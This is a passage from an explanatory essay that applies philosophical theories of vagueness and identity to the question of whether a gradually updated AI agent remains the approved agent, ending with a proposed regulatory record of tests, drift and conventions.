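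The proof is short because the definition rules out different verdicts on neighbouring versions. Halpern, by contrast, expects an observer who goes through a complete series to change her report at some point. The paper's case for watching gaps rests partly on letters from vision scientists. One of them explains that receptors in the eye run out of neurotransmitter when a person looks at one point for too long, which is not a problem for software that reviews every version.

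### Accepting every step but not the whole chain

Some logicians accept all twenty steps and object only to joining them together. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) presents this approach, called *strict-tolerant logic*. For example, suppose the regulator must divide the versions into "approved" and "not approved", and draws the line just after v10. If a colleague asks her about v11 alone the next day, she might well include it because it is so similar to v10. She might equally well leave out v10 if asked about it alone.

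Cobreros and his colleagues turn this leeway into two further kinds of truth:

- A version is *tolerantly* the approved agent if at least one version similar to it is on the approved side of the line.
- A version is *strictly* the approved agent if every version similar to it is on the approved side.

Every version counts as similar to itself. With the line after v10, and versions counted as similar if their refusal rates are within 3 points, the chain divides as follows:

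| Versions | Strictly the approved agent? | On the approved side of the line? | Tolerantly the approved agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0–v7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| v8–v10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| v11–v13 | No | No | Yes |
| v14–v20 | No | No | No |

A version is tolerantly *not* the approved agent if it isn't strictly the approved agent. Versions v8 to v13 are therefore tolerantly both the approved agent and not the approved agent, which is how this logic describes borderline cases.

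An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. For example, "v10 is the approved agent" follows from "v7 is the approved agent" and "v10 is similar to v7". These definitions also allow a second step, to v13, but not a third, to v16. The regulator can't restart from v10, because v10 is not strictly the approved agent.

Three versions are enough to show the effect in a simpler form of the logic, which van Rooij (2014), in *Being Tolerant about Identity?*, uses. Statements have the value 1, ½ or 0. A value of 1 is strictly true, and any value above 0 is tolerantly true. Two versions are similar if their values differ by less than 1. Imagine a chain with only three versions:

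| Version | Value of "this is the approved agent" | Strictly true? | Tolerantly true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| b | ½ | No | Yes |
| c | 0 | No | No |

Here a is similar to b, and b is similar to c, but a is not similar to c. The inference from a to b is valid. So is the inference from b to c, because if b had the value 1, any version similar to b would have a value above 0. But b has only the value ½, so it can't serve as a strict premise, and nothing follows about c. (Under the original definitions this takes four versions. If a is strictly approved, b must be on the approved side of the line, which makes c tolerantly approved.)

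The drawback is that validity is no longer transitive, so A can imply B and B can imply C without A implying C. Cobreros and colleagues point out that people seem to reason this way when faced with a sorites. They also show that every classically valid argument remains valid, so transitivity fails only in arguments that use similarity.

Although each comparison in the chain was sound, v20 is not the approved agent, even in the tolerant sense. This gives the regulator a logical reason against accepting v3 only because it resembles v0 and then using v3 as the standard for v6.

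The theory still leaves some sharp boundaries. It starts from a line after v10 and produces new ones after v7 and v13. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that the theory makes borderline cases definite.

Smith also objects that in any theory with only three truth values, the middle value cannot be very close to both true and false, so jolts remain. In their later paper, Cobreros and colleagues reply that the middle value can stand for "both true and false". A statement with that value shares truth with its neighbour on one side and falsity with its neighbour on the other. They compare it to the range of greys, which runs from nearly black to nearly white. On this reading, only a direct move from 1 (true) to 0 (false) would be a jolt.

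### Tolerant identity

Van Rooij applies the same logic to identity itself, not only to descriptions like "is the approved agent". The sorites relies on the principle that whatever is true of one thing is true of anything similar enough. He says this looks almost exactly like the substitution of identicals, often called Leibniz's law. He finds it odd that nearly everyone rejects the first principle and keeps the second, so he keeps both.

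In his account, a = b is strictly true if a and b are the same thing, and tolerantly true if they are similar. If neighbouring versions are distinct but similar, "v0 is v1" has the value ½, while "v0 is v20" has the value 0. That allows all three of the regulator's claims to be at least tolerantly true:

- Each version is the same agent as the next, with a value of ½ for every pair.
- Identity is transitive, also with the value ½. In the worst case, both premises have the value ½ and the conclusion has the value 0, which gives the whole conditional a value of ½.
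- v20 is not v0, with the value 1.

The usual argument that these claims contradict each other needs the first two to be strictly true, and they are not.

Van Rooij uses the same approach to answer Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity. If it is indeterminate whether v10 is v0, then v10 has the property of being indeterminately identical to v0. But v0 lacks that property, since v0 is definitely v0. By Leibniz's law, v10 is therefore not v0, so their identity isn't indeterminate. Van Rooij accepts each inference but doesn't allow the last one to use "v10 is not v0" as a premise, because that conclusion is only tolerantly true.

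He also considers *relative identity*, the view that two things can be the same in one respect and different in another. A sculptor might shape a lump of clay into a statue called Goliath and later reshape it into one called David. It seems natural to say that Goliath and David are the same clay but different statues. Likewise, v0 and v20 might be the same product but different agents.

Counting then becomes a problem, because in van Rooij's first formulation it is tolerantly true that there is exactly one piece of clay, but also that there are exactly two, or three. He solves this by separating the terms for clay from the terms for statues. A company that has to report how many agents it runs would similarly need to say whether it is counting products or agents.

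Van Rooij argues only that identity could be vague or relative without violating Leibniz's law, and says he doesn't know whether it is. His logic therefore allows the regulator to treat v10 as a borderline case, but provides no evidence that it is one.

### Agents that both are and are not the same

In Graham Priest's *logic of paradox*, some statements are both true and false. The logic is *paraconsistent*, meaning that a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Cattermole (2016), in *Paraconsistent Logics and Identity*, compares it with strict-tolerant logic, using a row of 256 coloured sheets of paper that run from pure red to black in steps so small that neighbouring sheets look identical. If the first sheet is red and each sheet is identical to the next, the black sheet must be red too. He treats the ship of Theseus the same way, with each replaced plank corresponding to a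 change of colour.

Priest's logic requires premises and conclusions to meet the same standard, a value above 0. In the three-version model, this makes the sorites invalid at the step from b, at ½, to c, at 0, even if b and c are identical in the weak sense that the logic allows. The regulator can still join valid arguments together, but she can no longer assume that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. Under strict-tolerant logic, she can assume this but can't join the arguments.

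Cattermole judges the logics partly by five requirements. Identity should be transitive and allow the substitution of identicals. Vague identity and contradictory objects should be possible without absurdity. Valid inferences should be transitive, so that people can chain them. He also develops a third logic, based on how people use vague language. It is *non-monotonic*, so adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion.

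If v10 both is and is not the approved agent, the approval both applies and does not apply to it. That may be a fair description of a borderline case, but the operator can't use it to decide whether to switch the agent off.

Cattermole also discusses Thomas Hobbes's addition to the ship of Theseus, in which someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Cattermole argues that if identity means having all the same properties, the rebuilt ship is the original. A similar case could easily arise with an agent. If the operator restores v0 from the archive while v20 is still running, the restored copy has the same code, weights and memories as v0. By this standard, the copy has a better claim to the approval than v20, even though v20 has been in service all along.

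### Reid's officer and Parfit's chains

John Locke tied a person's identity to memory. In 1785 Thomas Reid raised an objection that has the same structure as the chain of versions. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

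Agents can lose memories in the same way. v10 may have notes from v0's sessions, and v20 may have notes from v10's, but a consolidation between v10 and v20 may have deleted everything about v0.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), responded by distinguishing two relations. Two people at different times are *psychologically connected* if direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that someone later carries out. They are *strongly* connected if there are enough of these links, and Parfit suggested that enough means at least half as many as normally hold from one day to the next. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it is transitive even though strong connectedness is not.

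To apply this to the chain, suppose every version has 100 memories, and each step replaces five of v0's memories with new ones. For simplicity, call two versions strongly connected if they share at least 50 memories.

| Version | Memories shared with v0 | Strongly connected to v0? | Continuous with v0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| v10 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| v11 | 45 | No | Yes |
| v20 | 0 | No | Yes |

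If "same agent" means strongly connected, each version is the same agent as the one before it and v20 is not the same agent as v0, but the relation is not transitive. If it means continuous, each version is still the same agent as the one before it and the relation is transitive, so v20 is the same agent as v0. The three claims may seem plausible together because people switch between these meanings.

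Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his examples, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they would then be the same person as each other. Yet his relation to each is as good as it would have been if only one had survived. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, which he called Relation R. An operator can easily create a similar case by loading v0 onto two servers and letting the copies learn separately.

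Derek Parfit also imagined a range of cases in which more and more of one person's cells and psychology are replaced by another's. He thought that in the middle cases it is an "empty" question whether the original person is still there, because someone who knew exactly what had changed would already know everything. On this view, once we know that v20 has none of v0's memories but is linked to v0 by an unbroken chain of versions, there is no further fact to learn about whether they are the same agent.

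*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* also distinguishes identity from survival. An eighty-year-old may have kept nothing of his childhood identity, but nobody would say that the child had died. Similarly, v0 might survive as v20 without being identical to it.

People who believe identity depends on some further fact, such as a soul, reject Parfit's conclusion. Parfit also asked what a person has reason to care about in his own future, while the regulator may care more about how many harmful answers the agent gives than about shared memories. An agent could keep all of v0's memories and still stop refusing malware requests.

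### What an agent could have been

Philosophers have found the same structure in puzzles of tolerance, which concern how things might have been. Suppose v0 could have been trained with 5% of its data replaced and still been the same agent. Had it been trained that way, it could presumably have differed by another 5%, and so on. Twenty such steps imply that v0 could have been trained on entirely different data and still been the same agent, which many people would deny.

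One response is to deny that whatever is possibly possible is possible. But the resulting situation is still among all the ways the world could have been, and *Bricker Bounds of Possibility Review* (2023) notes that defenders of this response have to explain why it isn't relevant to what the object could have been. Another response is David Lewis's *counterpart theory*. On this theory, "v0 could have had different training data" means that some other possible situation contains a *counterpart* of v0, something that resembles it closely enough, with different data. Since resemblance is not transitive, a counterpart of a counterpart of v0 need not be a counterpart of v0. Ramachandran (2020), in *Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory*, argues that a satisfactory solution needs a theory of this kind, even for people who don't share Lewis's belief that other possible worlds are real.

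If counterpart theory were applied to versions over time, v0 would count as "still running" if the current version resembled it closely enough, as v1 does but v20 does not. The regulator would treat v0 and v1 as two things, with v1 counting as a continuation of v0. This would mean giving up transitivity for the relation between versions but keeping it for identity.

MacKay (2025), in *Counterpart theory and tolerance*, argues that counterpart theory can solve the sorites with transitive counterpart relations, although both its supporters and its critics usually assume that it needs a non-transitive one. In his solution, names and variables shift with context instead. This suggests that "the approved agent" might change its reference between v0 and v20. Each step could then be true when stated, but the argument would fail because its steps are not all about the same thing. If MacKay is right,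 the regulator can resist the sorites without giving up transitivity. But like Fara, she would have to accept that the meaning of her approval depends on context, unless she fixes it in writing.

Jacinto (2025) models "the same as" in the ship of Theseus with *near-equality*, a relation from the mathematics of infinitely small numbers that holds between two quantities when their difference is infinitely small. Near-equality is transitive over any finite number of steps, because a finite number of infinitely small differences add up to an infinitely small one. Only an infinitely large number of steps can add up to a real change. This suits a perfectly smooth change better than the example chain, which loses twenty points in twenty steps, so its steps can't all be infinitely small.

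### What a judge can record

None of these theories offers a test that settles whether v20 is the same agent as v0. A regulator, auditor or court can still make a decision that others can check if the record contains four things.

| Entry | Example for v20 |
|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 fresh harmful prompts per version, with the same judge and scoring rule |
| Drift | Refusals down by 20 points (90% interval: 17.5 to 22.5) |
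| Reference | The archived copy of v0, rerun on the same day |
| Convention | The approval lapses if the interval includes a fall of more than 3 points |

The first three entries don't depend on any theory of identity. The convention settles what the theories leave undecided, so the record should also include who adopted it, when, and for what purpose. As with a test margin, the regulator should choose the convention before she sees the results and store it where the agent can't edit it.

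If the measured scores equal the true rates, v1 keeps the approval in this example because the largest fall in its interval is 2.7 points, but v2 loses it because its interval reaches about 3.8. With 10,000 prompts per version, v2 would also keep the approval, because its interval would reach only about 2.6. The boundary therefore depends partly on how much testing the operator does. That is acceptable if the regulator wants the operator to show that the agent has changed little, but she shouldn't describe the boundary as the point where v0 ceased to exist.

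Different purposes may call for different conventions. For a safety approval, it makes sense to require closeness to v0, because the evidence of safety came from tests on v0. For liability, continuity may work better. If a company is responsible for v0 and every version descended from it, it can't escape a claim by making twenty small updates. So v20 could be the same agent for compensation but not for approval, provided the record specifies which convention applies to each.
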